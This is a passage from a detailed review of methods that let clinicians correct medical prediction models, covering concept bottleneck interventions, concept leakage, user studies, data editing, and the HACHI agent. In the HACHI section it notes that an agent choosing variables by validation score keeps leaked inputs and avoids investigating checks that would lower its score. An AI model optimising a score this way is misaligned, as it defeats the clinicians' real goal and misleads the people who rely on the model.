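| Readmission risk in the group | 1.9% before, 1.9% after | 16.2% before, 3.0% after |
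| Patients in the group | 3,922 before, 3,958 after | 464 before, 839 after |
| AUC of the whole model | 0.705 before, 0.706 after | 0.705 before, 0.704 after |

Yang concludes that the model can take in feedback without losing accuracy, but the replacement rules are less reassuring. After the first objection, the software swapped one count of blood tests for another and left the other two conditions unchanged. If the doctor objected because the number of tests reflects staff habits, the same objection applies to the new rule. Penalties on rejected features have the same substitution problem. After the second objection, the software replaced a rule that identified high-risk patients with one about a missing test in low-risk patients.

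The second objection may have been mistaken. In their later paper, whose authors include an intensive care specialist, Yang and colleagues kept the original rule and took a raised white blood cell count as a sign of infection. Leiden Bio Science Park's *LUMC develops explainable AI to help decide when ICU patients are ready* describes the same group as a reason for doctors to run more tests or delay discharge, and adds that the model is not yet in use.

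## Correcting the concepts a model predicts first

The Leiden doctor could object to a rule about white blood cells because doctors know what a blood count means. A radiologist cannot check a network that reads X-rays in the same way, because its inputs are pixels, which have no clinical meaning individually. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that a radiologist can judge, such as whether the X-ray shows a bone spur, and then computes its output from those concepts alone. A clinician who sees a wrongly predicted concept can correct its value, which researchers call a concept intervention, and the software then recomputes the output.

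### From input to concepts to output

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned ordinary networks into such models by resizing one layer so that it had one unit per concept. The first part of the network, g, computes the concepts from the input x, and the second part, f, computes the output from the concepts:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Training requires cases labelled with every concept as well as the outcome. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes:

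1. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from the inputs, and f learns separately to predict the outcome from the *true* concepts.
2. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from the concepts that g predicts, including its errors.
3. In joint training, both parts learn at once from the loss "outcome loss + λ · concept loss". With λ close to zero, the result is an ordinary network whose middle layer need not match the concepts.

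The medical test used 36,369 cases from a study of people at risk of knee osteoarthritis. The model predicted a severity grade from 0 to 3, and its ten concepts included bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.435 grades with independent training and 0.418 with the other two schemes, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. The bottleneck therefore did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network.

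The researchers then had software replace predicted concepts with the values that radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the error from just over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model had the lowest error once all ten were correct, because f had learned from true concepts, but it did slightly worse than the others without corrections. The task suits this method because radiologists assign the grade from these same findings, so the correct concepts supply much of the answer. Few clinical outcomes have a comparable list of findings. Code for the method is public.

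A bottleneck can also reduce reliance on shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds that matched the species in training but not in testing. The joint model misclassified 48% of the test images, compared with 63% for the ordinary network. Many species share a concept such as wing colour, so it appears against many backgrounds and no single background predicts it.

### A correction for one patient

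Suppose a model has two concepts and computes

log odds = −2 + 1.5c₁ + c₂

For one patient, the model predicts c₁ = 0.9 and c₂ = 0.2. The log odds are −2 + 1.35 + 0.2 = −0.45, or a risk of 39%. A clinician sees that the first finding is an artefact of the image and sets c₁ to 0. The log odds fall to −1.8 and the risk to 14%. The clinician judges only whether the finding is present, and the model's weight of 1.5 determines how much the finding contributes to the predicted risk.

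Correcting one patient's concepts doesn't change the model, so the next patient with the same artefact will get the same wrong concept. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, add a memory that reuses corrections. When a user corrects a case, the software stores the correction with the case's encoding, the list of numbers that enters the last layer of g. For each new case, it finds the nearest stored encoding and applies the matching correction if the distance is below a threshold. Otherwise, it leaves the prediction unchanged.

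On altered bird photographs, the memory raised accuracy from 64.8% to 69.1%, while fine-tuning the network, which takes more computation, raised it to 74.7%. On coloured digits, accuracy rose from 68.6% to 74.9% with the memory and to 88.1% with fine-tuning. The memory did better than fine-tuning only on a set of digits with very few nines. The researchers simulated all corrections from the true labels, but in a hospital, clinicians would sometimes make mistakes, and the memory would repeat them. The code is public.

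Other errors are in f. A doctor could not fix the asthma error by correcting a concept, because the patients do have asthma and the model gives it the wrong weight. *Posthoc Concept Bottleneck Models* distinguishes an intervention, which changes one prediction, from a global edit, which changes the model for every case. In the example above, changing the weight from 1.5 to 0 would also give this patient a risk of 14%. But it would lower the predicted risk of every later patient who really has the finding, so a clinician has to decide whether the error is in the concept or in its weight.

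Errors can also come from the training labels. In *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) propose using influence functions to correct mislabelled concepts and to add or remove patients' records without retraining the model from scratch.

### Which concept to check first

A clinician has no time to check dozens of concepts for each patient. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) use software to select concepts that are both uncertain and influential for a person to check first. With five concepts checked per case, the method's accuracy was 5–10% higher than that of competing methods on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays.

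The two-concept model shows how such a rule works. If the concept scores are treated as probabilities, checking c₁ has a 90% chance of raising the risk from 39% to 43% and a 10% chance of lowering it to 14%, an average change of 5.7 percentage points. Checking c₂ has a 20% chance of raising the risk to 59% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 34%, an average change of 7.7 points. The software would therefore ask about c₂ first, although c₁ has the larger weight. If the clinician stopped after that question, the software would miss the artefact, because rules based on uncertainty are poor at catching mistakes the model makes confidently.

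*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also accounts for the expert's time and considers two ways to save it. An expert can correct related concepts as a group, for example by naming a bird's wing colour once instead of answering yes or no for each colour. A batch of cases can also share a fixed total number of corrections, so that difficult cases receive more.

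One answer can update other concepts too. If a bird's main colour is yellow, its crown is probably yellow as well. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, represent the concepts' log odds η as a multivariate normal distribution, whose covariances Σ record which concepts tend to occur together. For two concepts, correcting the first moves the mean of the second by

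(Σ₂₁ / Σ₁₁) × (η₁′ − μ₁)

where μ₁ is the predicted log odds of the first concept and η₁′ the corrected value. In the example, μ₁ is 2.2. Suppose the correction moves it to −2.2 and the ratio of covariance to variance is 0.5. The log odds of c₂ then fall by 2.2, which lowers c₂ from 0.2 to about 0.03 and the patient's risk from 14% to 12%. Vandenhirtz and colleagues keep η₁′ within a confidence region, because an extreme value would override whatever the image indicates about the other concepts. Their method made simulated corrections more effective on synthetic tables and natural images, and the code is public. It does assume that the usual association holds for the patient at hand, and a patient with an unusual combination of findings may get a correct concept changed to a wrong one.

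### Opening an existing network to correction

Most trained networks have no concept layer. Koh and colleagues took an ordinary knee X-ray network and trained linear probes, which are simple models that predict a concept from the network's internal activations. The probes' typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models, and the researchers saw no clear way to adjust the activations to change one concept without changing others.

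Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer a way that needs concept labels only for a small validation set:

1. Software trains a probe q to predict the concepts from the activations z of one layer.
2. A clinician supplies concept values c′. Software searches for new activations z′ that make the following sum small:

   λ · concept loss(q(z′), c′) + distance(z, z′)

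The first term brings the probe's reading close to the clinician's values, and the second keeps the activations close to the originals. The later layers then compute a new output from z′.

An edit that makes the probe predict the corrected concepts may still leave the model's output unchanged or make it worse, because the later layers never learned to use the probe's concepts. Laguna and colleagues therefore define intervenability as the average prediction loss before a correction minus the average loss after it. They then fine-tune the later layers to increase this difference.

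They tested the procedure on two public collections of chest X-rays, from hospitals in Boston and Stanford. The task was to detect whether an X-ray showed any abnormal finding, and the concepts were 13 other labels drawn from radiologists' reports, such as oedema and fracture. Correct concepts nearly determine the answer, since a patient with a fracture has an abnormal finding. Correcting the concepts did not improve the original network's predictions, but it did improve the fine-tuned network's, and by more than it improved those of a concept bottleneck model. On the Boston images, the fine-tuned network also had the highest AUC before any correction, at 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the original and 0.765 for the bottleneck model. The corrections were again simulated. The code is public.

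### How a right correction can make a prediction worse

A concept score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than the concept itself. Suppose a jointly trained model predicts death from a concept "fluid in the lungs", which the training labels record only as present or absent. The amount of fluid also matters, so training can lower the outcome loss by giving patients with a lot of fluid a score of 0.95 and patients with a little a score of 0.6. If the log odds of death are −6 + 8c, where c is the score, the predicted risks are 83% and 23%.

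A clinician reviews a patient with a little fluid. The model scores the fluid concept at 0.6, but the fluid is clearly present, so the clinician sets the concept to 1. The predicted risk rises sharply to 88%. The correction is right, but it erases the model's only information about the amount of fluid. If the patient survives, the cross-entropy is 2.13, compared with 0.26 without the correction.

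This is concept leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − accuracy of the best possible predictor from the true concepts, 0)

A bottleneck model that predicts better than the true concepts allow must be using other information. In the knee study, a joint model with λ = 0.01 learned concepts that matched the radiologists' poorly, and correcting them slightly increased its error.

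A correction can also make a prediction worse without leakage, if it removes one of two errors that had partly cancelled out. If the second finding were present in the patient with the artefact, the log odds with both concepts correct would be −1 and the risk 27%. The original prediction of 39% would then be 12 points too high, and correcting only c₁ would lower it to 14%, nearly 13 points too low.

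Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how often incomplete correction does harm. They used hybrid models, which pass some unlabelled numbers to f alongside the concepts, and trained them on bird photographs with 80 sets of 50 concepts. Software then corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. The harm tended to be greater for sets that explained less of the differences between species. This is discouraging for medicine, where a short list of findings seldom explains an outcome fully.

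### Remedies for leakage

The most direct remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches f. The two patients with fluid in their lungs would then have the same score, and a score correctly rounded to 1 would need no correction. But the model could no longer tell the two patients apart. Independent training has a similar effect, because f learns only from true concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues draw each 0 or 1 at random according to the concept's predicted probability and average the output over many draws, so scores of 0.95 and 0.6 would still lead to different predictions. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty during training that limits the extra information in the concept scores. On bird photographs, accuracy rose each time software corrected another group of concepts.

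Other researchers give the extra information a separate side channel. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes models that use additional, unlabelled concepts for this. Adding labelled concepts would help more, since a clinician can check those. Clinicians can supply them, or an AI agent can, as in a system called HACHI. A side channel does not always solve the problem. Laguna and colleagues added one to bottleneck models built on a trained network, but corrections still harmed these models on synthetic data with missing concepts.

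Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers computed from the input. A correction swaps the list for "present" with the list for "absent", but both lists can carry information beyond the concept itself, so this leakage can remain after the correction. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that concept embedding models tend to leak more and may be harder to interpret. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) replies that they respond to corrections at least as well as models with very little leakage. It argues that leakage is harmless if corrections do not overwrite the extra information and each concept's own information stays with that concept.

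Verghese and colleagues prove that conditions of this kind do not guarantee safety. They construct cases in which the conditions hold almost exactly and a correction still does as much harm as one likes. Their remedy is to train for correction directly. One existing penalty is the loss after software has corrected every concept. They add a second, averaged over random sets S of corrected concepts and one further concept i:

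max(0, loss after correcting S and i − loss after correcting S)

It is zero whenever the extra correction helps or makes no difference. With the first penalty alone, correcting all 50 bird concepts lowered the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction orders raised the loss above its starting value at some point. The second penalty reduced this to 51.4%. These percentages count any rise, however small. The average size of the largest rise along the way fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004, and accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

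### When people make the corrections

In all of these experiments, software simulates the expert by copying the recorded labels, so every correction agrees with them and takes nobody's time. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to use a concept bottleneck model. Each participant diagnosed ten images as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth. The model predicted 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right on 70% of the images. Participants could move a slider for each concept and watch the prediction change.

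Seven of the 12 participants used the sliders. They made 93 changes, 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. The changes mostly made the concepts more accurate or left their accuracy the same, but the model's diagnoses did not generally improve. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighted the concepts differently than the doctors did. Participants who made changes diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few people.

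Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time on images where they changed nothing. When they made changes, their final diagnosis matched the model's original one only 66% of the time, which is closer to the model's true accuracy. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that using the sliders prevents excessive trust. But doctors are more likely to use a slider when they already disagree with the model, and this alone could produce the gap. No group worked without the model, so the study cannot show whether the model helped. The code is public.

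A much larger experiment included such a group, though its participants were not clinicians and its tasks were not medical. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, analysed responses from 705 people recruited online. One task was to recognise fraudulent emails, using concepts such as "time pressure" that are partly a matter of opinion. The other was to tell apart two species of sparrow by visible features such as a striped chest. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. The table shows the share of items that participants classified correctly.

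| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted class and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the benefit came from having any help from the model, and the differences among the three kinds of help could be due to chance. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised that group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, which was higher than with the predicted class alone by a margin that was just statistically significant. Accuracy on emails did not improve. The people who used the feature may have been more diligent, but diligence should have helped with emails too. Bogani and colleagues conclude that corrections help when people find the task difficult and can easily see whether a concept is present. The first condition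 did not hold for the dermatologists, who all said they could diagnose skin diseases from images. Code and data are public.

Clinicians can also influence the weight of each concept during training. Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, collected clinicians' rankings of how important each concept is to each diagnosis. As the model trains, software removes one concept at a time and records how far the predicted probability falls. An added loss favours large falls for concepts that clinicians ranked highly and small falls for the rest. In the two-concept example, removing c₁ lowers the predicted risk by 25 points and removing c₂ lowers it by 5. If clinicians considered c₂ more important, the loss would penalise these weights.

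Pang and colleagues tested this with 11 concepts for white blood cells and 22 for skin conditions. Real clinicians ranked the concepts, and no one had to correct individual cases. Classification improved on images from unseen datasets that had been prepared differently, but not on images like those used in training. Similarly, Digitale's panel produced a gain only in the second intensive care unit. One of the three reviewers of Pang's paper objected that the comparison left out newer concept models, and asked what happens when the list of concepts is incomplete. A ranking can't add missing concepts, because it only redistributes weight among those on the list.

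## Changing the data and the variables, directly or through an AI agent

Clinicians can change the training data by adding or deleting variables and by choosing which patients the model learns from. These changes work with any kind of model, although most of the evidence comes from tree-based and linear models. In the newest studies, clinicians direct an AI agent that does the modelling.

### What each change does

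Take the 1,000 pneumonia patients from the earlier example of a flat response, in which 11% of the 900 patients without asthma died and 5% of the 100 with asthma. If asthma is the only input, an expert can change the prediction for asthmatic patients in three ways:

- Delete the asthma variable. Everyone then gets the pooled rate, 10.4%.
- Remove the records of all asthmatic patients. A tree-based model then predicts 11% for everyone, including future patients with asthma.
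- Remove only the asthmatic patients who went straight to intensive care. If 90 of them did and 2 of those died, the other 10 include 3 deaths, and the prediction for asthma rises to 30%.

Only the last change makes asthma raise the predicted risk, as doctors expect. It is also the least reliable, because the 30% comes from ten patients whom doctors may have kept out of intensive care because they looked less ill. A fair comparison would also leave out the patients without asthma who went straight to intensive care.

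If the expert deletes the asthma variable, another input, such as wheezing, can stand in for it. Removing the asthmatic patients' records prevents this but causes a different problem in neural networks. When asthma is 0 for every training patient, the gradient for its weights is always zero, so fitting the data never moves them from their random starting values. A later patient with asthma would then get an arbitrary change in predicted risk, so the expert has to delete the variable as well as the records.

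Limiting a variable's range also removes records. If an expert excludes patients over 80, the fitted model still gives a prediction for a 90-year-old. A tree-based model uses the value it learned for the oldest remaining patients, while logistic regression extends its fitted slope to older ages. Limits are most useful where extreme values are errors, such as a blood pressure of zero that stands for a missing measurement. Limits on something that happens after the prediction, such as length of stay, are risky because they can change the death rate in the training data among patients who looked the same on arrival.

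### Health workers edit a diabetes dataset

For *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) built a website where health workers could make such changes themselves. The data covered 768 Pima Indian women and included eight variables for predicting diabetes, such as glucose and body mass index. In the manual mode, users switched variables off and set upper and lower limits with sliders. In the automated mode, software listed problems such as outliers, correlated variables and the small share of patients with diabetes, and corrected those the user selected. It then refitted a random forest and displayed the new accuracy. The code is public.

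Seventy nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants and trainees, recruited through the University of Maribor in Slovenia, had 15 minutes to improve the model's accuracy. One group saw a dashboard describing the data, another saw one describing the model, and a third saw both. Of the participants who saw both, 88.8% improved the accuracy, compared with a reported 59.25% for the data dashboard and 40% for the model dashboard. The last two labels may be swapped, because the percentages match 16 of 27 people and 10 of 25, but the data group had 25 members and the model group had 27. The combined dashboard had the highest success rate either way, though the researchers had excluded 22 of 92 recruits for unfinished tasks or questions. The combined group was the smallest, with 18 people, so if more people dropped out of it, those who stayed may have been unusually persistent.

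In all three groups, manual changes raised accuracy more often than automated ones, but participants had chosen freely between the two modes. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) therefore randomly assigned 74 health workers, 37 to each mode. This time the model was LightGBM, which uses boosted decision trees, and participants had ten minutes.

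In the manual group, 84% of participants (about 31 people) improved on the original accuracy, compared with 67% (about 25) in the automated group. This difference could be due to chance, but the participants' final accuracies give stronger evidence. The reported test statistic implies that a random member of the manual group had a higher final accuracy than a random member of the automated group about 77% of the time (p < 0.001). The test compares ranks, so it does not measure the size of the gain.

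Trust rose slightly in both groups, and the researchers detected no difference between the changes (p = 0.896). With 37 people in each group, they could have missed a modest difference. Participants' scores on a test of how well they understood the system rose significantly only in the manual group, but the changes did not differ significantly between the groups.

Bhattacharya and colleagues do not state which patients they used to measure accuracy in the 2025 study. The 2024 study used the test set, and participants saw their accuracy after every refit and could keep their best attempt. If the same was true in 2025, participants were choosing changes by their effect on accuracy in the test patients. If the test set held a fifth of the 768 records, or 154, classifying one more patient correctly would raise accuracy by 0.65 percentage points and count as an improvement. Someone who tried several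 arbitrary changes would then have a good chance of finding one that raised accuracy. A fairer test would use other patients whose results the participants never saw.

The task also scored changes by accuracy, whether or not they made clinical sense, so correcting the asthma pattern would have counted as a failure. Scoring by accuracy may have put the automated group at a disadvantage, because one common automated correction adds artificial patients with diabetes to balance the two classes. This tends to make a model catch more cases but raise more false alarms. A screening clinic might welcome that, even if overall accuracy fell.

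No group without medical training took part, so the study cannot separate the effect of clinical knowledge from that of trial and error. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and relied on their own reports of how well they knew the variables. Sixty of the 74 were in their twenties. *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) reports that people with more experience made manual changes more confidently and effectively, which suggests that knowledge helped, but it gives no figures. Ten minutes is also too short to find out how a hospital collected its data, which several participants asked to know.

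### Physicians choose variables for a delirium model

Physicians were involved for longer in *Can Physician Expertise Improve Machine Learning Identification of Delirium?* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Delirium is a sudden state of confusion that hospital staff often miss. The researchers used 3,862 admissions to six hospitals in the Toronto area between April 2010 and March 2015, about a quarter of them with delirium. Physicians listed the factors they considered important. After software screened the variables, the physicians restored clinically meaningful ones, especially abnormal blood tests and a score computed from the text of radiology reports. This left 324 variables, compared with 301 for an automated version that used the same sources. The researchers do not link to any code.

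Their main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged patients who have delirium) and recall (the share of patients with delirium whom the model flags). They trained gradient-boosted trees on the first four and a half years and tested them on the last six months. The patient counts in the table are reconstructed from the published rates.

| | With physician input | Automated selection |
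|---|---|---|
| F1, last six months | 0.719 | 0.652 |
| AUC, last six months | 0.902 | 0.882 |
| Patients with delirium found, of 133 | 97 | 87 |
| False alarms among 376 other patients | 40 | 47 |
| Average F1 over ten six-month periods | 0.701 | 0.749 |
| Standard deviation of F1 over those periods | 0.024 | 0.136 |

The size of the test set is uncertain. Qin and colleagues report 104 admissions, but the rates in their main comparison fit 509, which is also the total minus the 3,353 training admissions. A separate table does describe 104 admissions from the same six months. In that table, the model with physician input has an F1 of only 0.646, and the rates imply that 38 of the 104 patients (37%) had delirium, although the researchers report 23% to 28% for every period. With 38 cases, each one detected or missed changes the recall by 2.6 percentage points.

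The choice of test period matters even more. The researchers also held out each of the ten periods in turn and trained on the other nine. The automated version had the higher average F1, although its scores varied much more. The F1 of 0.719 was the highest that the version with physician input reached in any period, while the automated version's 0.652 was well below its own average. The automated version's average is above the other version's maximum, so Qin and colleagues cannot be right that physician input gave a higher F1 in every period. The results support a claim that physician input made performance steadier, but not that it made the model more accurate overall.

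Some of the strongest predictors also make it unclear what the model detects. They include the emergency department diagnosis code for delirium itself (F05), orders for antipsychotic drugs, which doctors use to treat delirium, and where the patient went after discharge. Qin and colleagues reply that reviewers assigned the delirium labels from patients' charts, independently of the codes. They also recommend using the model to help detect delirium rather than to give early warning of it.

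A doctor who enters F05 has already recognised delirium, so flagging that patient adds little, even though separate labelling means that the code and the label can disagree. The researchers do not report the model's recall among patients without the code, which would be the useful result. The physicians' own list included length of stay, discharge destination and death, which nobody knows while the patient is still on the ward. Expert review therefore does not guarantee that someone checks when each variable becomes available.

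### HACHI: an agent proposes and a clinical team corrects

Clinical notes contain far more possible variables than a table, and no team could list them all. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, use a language model to search the notes and a clinical team to correct the search. Their system, HACHI, produces a concept bottleneck model in which each concept is the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the note mention the patient experiencing a headache?" The code is public. Each round has seven steps:

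1. The language model reads every patient's notes and lists key phrases, with synonyms and broader terms.
2. Software fits a logistic regression to find the phrases most strongly associated with the outcome.
3. From these phrases and its general medical knowledge, the language model proposes a fixed number of questions.
4. It answers each question for each patient from the notes.
5. Software fits another logistic regression to the answers, with a penalty that favours small coefficients.
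6. The agent reconsiders one question at a time. It looks for phrases that explain what the other questions miss, proposes replacements, and keeps the best one if it raises the AUC on validation patients. It repeats this for ten iterations.
7. The clinical team reviews the questions, the answers for individual patients, the wrong predictions and the performance on held-out patients. Data scientists turn the team's objections into new instructions, code or data, and the next round begins.

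The team spends one to two hours on each review. The finished model works without a language model, because a clinician can answer the questions at the bedside.

### Four rounds on brain injury in children

In the first case, the team tried to predict which children arriving at an emergency department after a head injury would be diagnosed with traumatic brain injury. A good prediction could spare some children the radiation of a CT scan. The team included an emergency paediatrician, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists. They selected 400 children with the diagnosis and 400 without it from two California hospital sites, Oakland and Mission Bay, and asked for five questions.

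| Round | Change before the round | AUC | What the team then noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; default instructions | 0.92 | "Brain bleed" was a predictor, and so was any mention of a coma score |
| 2 | Removed children with earlier scan results; required questions about the patient | 0.90 | A normal coma score *raised* the predicted risk |
| 3 | Required each coefficient to have the expected sign | 0.90 | AUC was 0.93 at Oakland but 0.71 at Mission Bay |
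| 4 | Gave the two sites equal weight | 0.91 | AUC was 0.93 at Oakland and 0.80 at Mission Bay |

The first model's AUC surprised the team. The model was supposed to help doctors decide whether to order a CT scan, which is how they usually learn of a brain bleed, so the researchers had left out notes written after a child's scan. When they investigated, they found that many children had been transferred from other hospitals, and their admission notes mentioned an earlier scan and diagnosis. This is data leakage, meaning that the inputs contain information that would not be available when someone uses the model. Removing the transferred children left 304 of the 400 cases.

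An agent that selects questions by AUC tends to keep a leaked variable, because leakage also raises the AUC on validation patients. Recognizing the leak took someone who knew when doctors learn of a brain bleed. Asking whether the note mentions a coma score was a different error, because whether a doctor writes the score down depends partly on habit. The team therefore required questions about the patient's condition rather than the note's contents.

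In round 3, the sign requirement worked like a monotonic constraint on each question, but the expected directions came from the language model, not the clinicians. The team saw the gap between the sites only when it calculated the AUC for each site separately. Oakland supplied three-quarters of the patients. Loss of consciousness, the strongest predictor, distinguished cases well there but not at Mission Bay. The team found this plausible because Oakland is a trauma centre that receives more serious cases referred from other hospitals.

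The final model uses loss of consciousness (coefficient 1.58), altered mental status (0.73), headache (0.25), head trauma (0.08) and a normal gait (−0.22). The predicted odds of a brain injury are therefore e^1.58, or about 4.9, times as high for a child who lost consciousness as for an otherwise identical child who did not. Because the researchers chose equal numbers of children with and without a brain injury, the model's probabilities would be much too high in an emergency department where only a small share of children have one. This choice does not affect the AUC.

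For comparison, PECARN, the rule doctors most often use for this decision, reached an AUC of 0.75 when the language model extracted its inputs from the same notes. But its developers designed it to miss as few clinically important injuries as possible, not to predict every diagnosis. A model built from a single list of suggested risk factors reached 0.88. With thresholds set to catch about 90% of cases, HACHI's final model correctly cleared 80.7% of the children without the diagnosis (95% interval 54.5% to 88.3%), compared with 64.2% for the single-list model (0% to 88.4%). The data are therefore consistent with no difference between the two.

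### Three rounds on kidney injury after surgery

The second case was to predict acute kidney injury in the week after general surgery from notes anaesthetists wrote before the operation. An anaesthetist, a clinical data analyst and two data scientists used data from 800 patients who developed the condition and 800 who did not, all from January 2016 to March 2024, and asked for ten questions. They tested the models on patients from April to December 2024.

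| Round | Change before the round | AUC, main period | AUC, later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; default instructions about patient characteristics | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Added surgical risk factors, more specific questions and the anaesthetist's examples | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 3 | Required precise definitions; encouraged questions about medicines | 0.73 | 0.76 |

After round 1, the team saw that all of the agent's questions were about the patient, although the type of operation often matters more. They changed the instructions, and the agent then asked about exploratory abdominal surgery, minimally invasive surgery and the need for a transfusion. This change produced the largest gain in either case. But part of the gain came from removing the researchers' own restriction, because the default instructions had told the agent to look only at patient characteristics.

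In round 3, the team worried that two clinicians might answer a question such as "Is the surgery high-risk?" differently. The revised question gives examples, such as an expected blood loss of more than 500 millilitres. Feng and colleagues suggest that clearer definitions made the answers more consistent and so raised the AUC from 0.70 to 0.73. In the later period, however, the AUC went from 0.77 to 0.76, which does not support this explanation. Clear definitions are still useful if clinicians will answer the questions themselves. The anaesthetist's idea about medicines led only to a mention of blood pressure drugs as one sign of hypertension, not to a separate question.

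The later period gives the best evidence for the method as a whole. HACHI's final model reached 0.76 in that period, compared with 0.67 for both an existing kidney injury score and a model built from a single list of 30 suggested factors. In the main period, the single-list model had reached 0.70, as high as HACHI's second round.

### Why the rounds are hard to compare

In the brain injury example, the set of patients changed along with the model. AUC is an average over pairs of one case and one control, so it depends on which cases are in the data. The 96 removed children made up 24% of the cases. If they made up the same share of the test cases and the first model ranked all of them above every control, its AUC on the remaining cases would be (0.92 − 0.24)/0.76, or about 0.895. The fall from 0.92 to 0.90 may therefore reflect only the removal of easy cases, and the two models may have performed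 equally well on the children for whom the prediction matters.

The team also saw results on held-out patients after every round. They introduced the site weights because of the low AUC at Mission Bay, so the rise from 0.71 to 0.80 is not an independent test of that change. Chance also plays a part, because the agent's search has random elements and a run with the same instructions can end with different questions. The results on later surgical patients avoid the first problem, because all three models were tested on the same new group and the team had not revised the instructions in response to it.

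Neither case shows how much of the improvement came from the clinicians. The round 1 model had no clinical feedback, but it also came from only one search, whereas the final models came after three or four. Feng and colleagues found that running more than ten iterations within a round did not significantly improve the AUC, so extra computing time alone probably does not explain the gains. But an agent could also criticise its own results and rewrite its instructions without clinicians. A fair comparison would run the agent for the same number of rounds with feedback from a second language model, and score both versions on patients whom neither had used. The single lists of risk factors cannot replace this comparison, because nobody revised them.

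An unguided agent might well have proposed surgical risk factors in a second round, but it would have been less likely to investigate the transferred children, because doing so lowered its score.

### Guided teams and unguided agents in a competition

*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, AgentDS, that compared people working with AI against AI alone. It had 17 prediction tasks in six industries, including three tasks in healthcare. Over ten days in October 2025, 29 teams submitted predictions, using any AI tools they chose. The organisers later ran AI tools alone on the same tasks. They converted each rank to a score between 0 and 1, with 1 the best. In healthcare, the tool MorphMind scored 0.699 and Julius AI scored 0.584. Over all six industries, the best tool running alone would have come ninth.

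Luo and colleagues conclude that human expertise remains essential, but the comparison was uneven. Teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions per task, while each tool had ten minutes. But the tools used Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from April 2026 that was not available to the teams, and stronger models have come out since. The organisers also designed the tasks to reward specialist knowledge, generating artificial data and checking that standard methods did poorly. No team worked without AI, so the claim that collaboration beats people alone remains untested. Two of the researchers belong to the company that makes MorphMind.

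*Human-Guided Agentic AI for Multimodal Clinical Prediction* (Pulavarthy, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six researchers from Indiana University directed an agent on the healthcare tasks. They came fifth, with a score of 0.843, and their code is public. The F1 scores in the table are averages over the two classes, and all the results come from cross-validation, which holds out each part of the training data in turn.

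| Task | Training cases | Agent's first attempt | After human guidance | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 5,000 | F1 0.846 | F1 0.896 | 5th |
| Emergency care costs over three years | 2,000 | Average error $467 | Average error $459 | 6th |
| Ready for discharge by day 11 | 1,000 | F1 0.49 | F1 0.73 | 3rd |

The largest gain came from changing how the data were represented. For the discharge task, the agent proposed feeding ten days of vital signs into a recurrent neural network, which reads the values in sequence. The researchers thought 1,000 patients were too few for this, so they had the agent calculate averages, trends and variability and give these to tree-based models, which raised the F1 by 0.18. They also replaced a general method for counting words with a search for terms such as "ambulat" (for "ambulatory" or "ambulating"), because the daily notes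 were only 10 to 20 words long. Linking the hospital stays to earlier admissions and costs raised the F1 by another 0.05.

The agent's first attempt at this task used only two variables, the ward and the reason for admission, so almost any further work would have improved it. Pulavarthy and colleagues did not let the agent continue alone for the 10 to 15 hours that people spent on each task. MorphMind's scores after ten minutes correspond to about seventh place on readmission and sixth on discharge, not far behind the guided team. The team's estimates of each decision's contribution are also inconsistent. The listed gains in F1 add up to 0.088, not the stated total of 0.065, and the discharge model's F1 is 0.732 in one place and 0.785 in another.

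The most important variable in that model was the average length of the daily notes. HACHI's team had rejected a similar predictor because it reflected how staff write. The organisers may have built note length into the artificial data as a harmless clue, but in a real hospital it could change with a new computer system or a busy week.

### A clinician names a shortcut in chest X-rays

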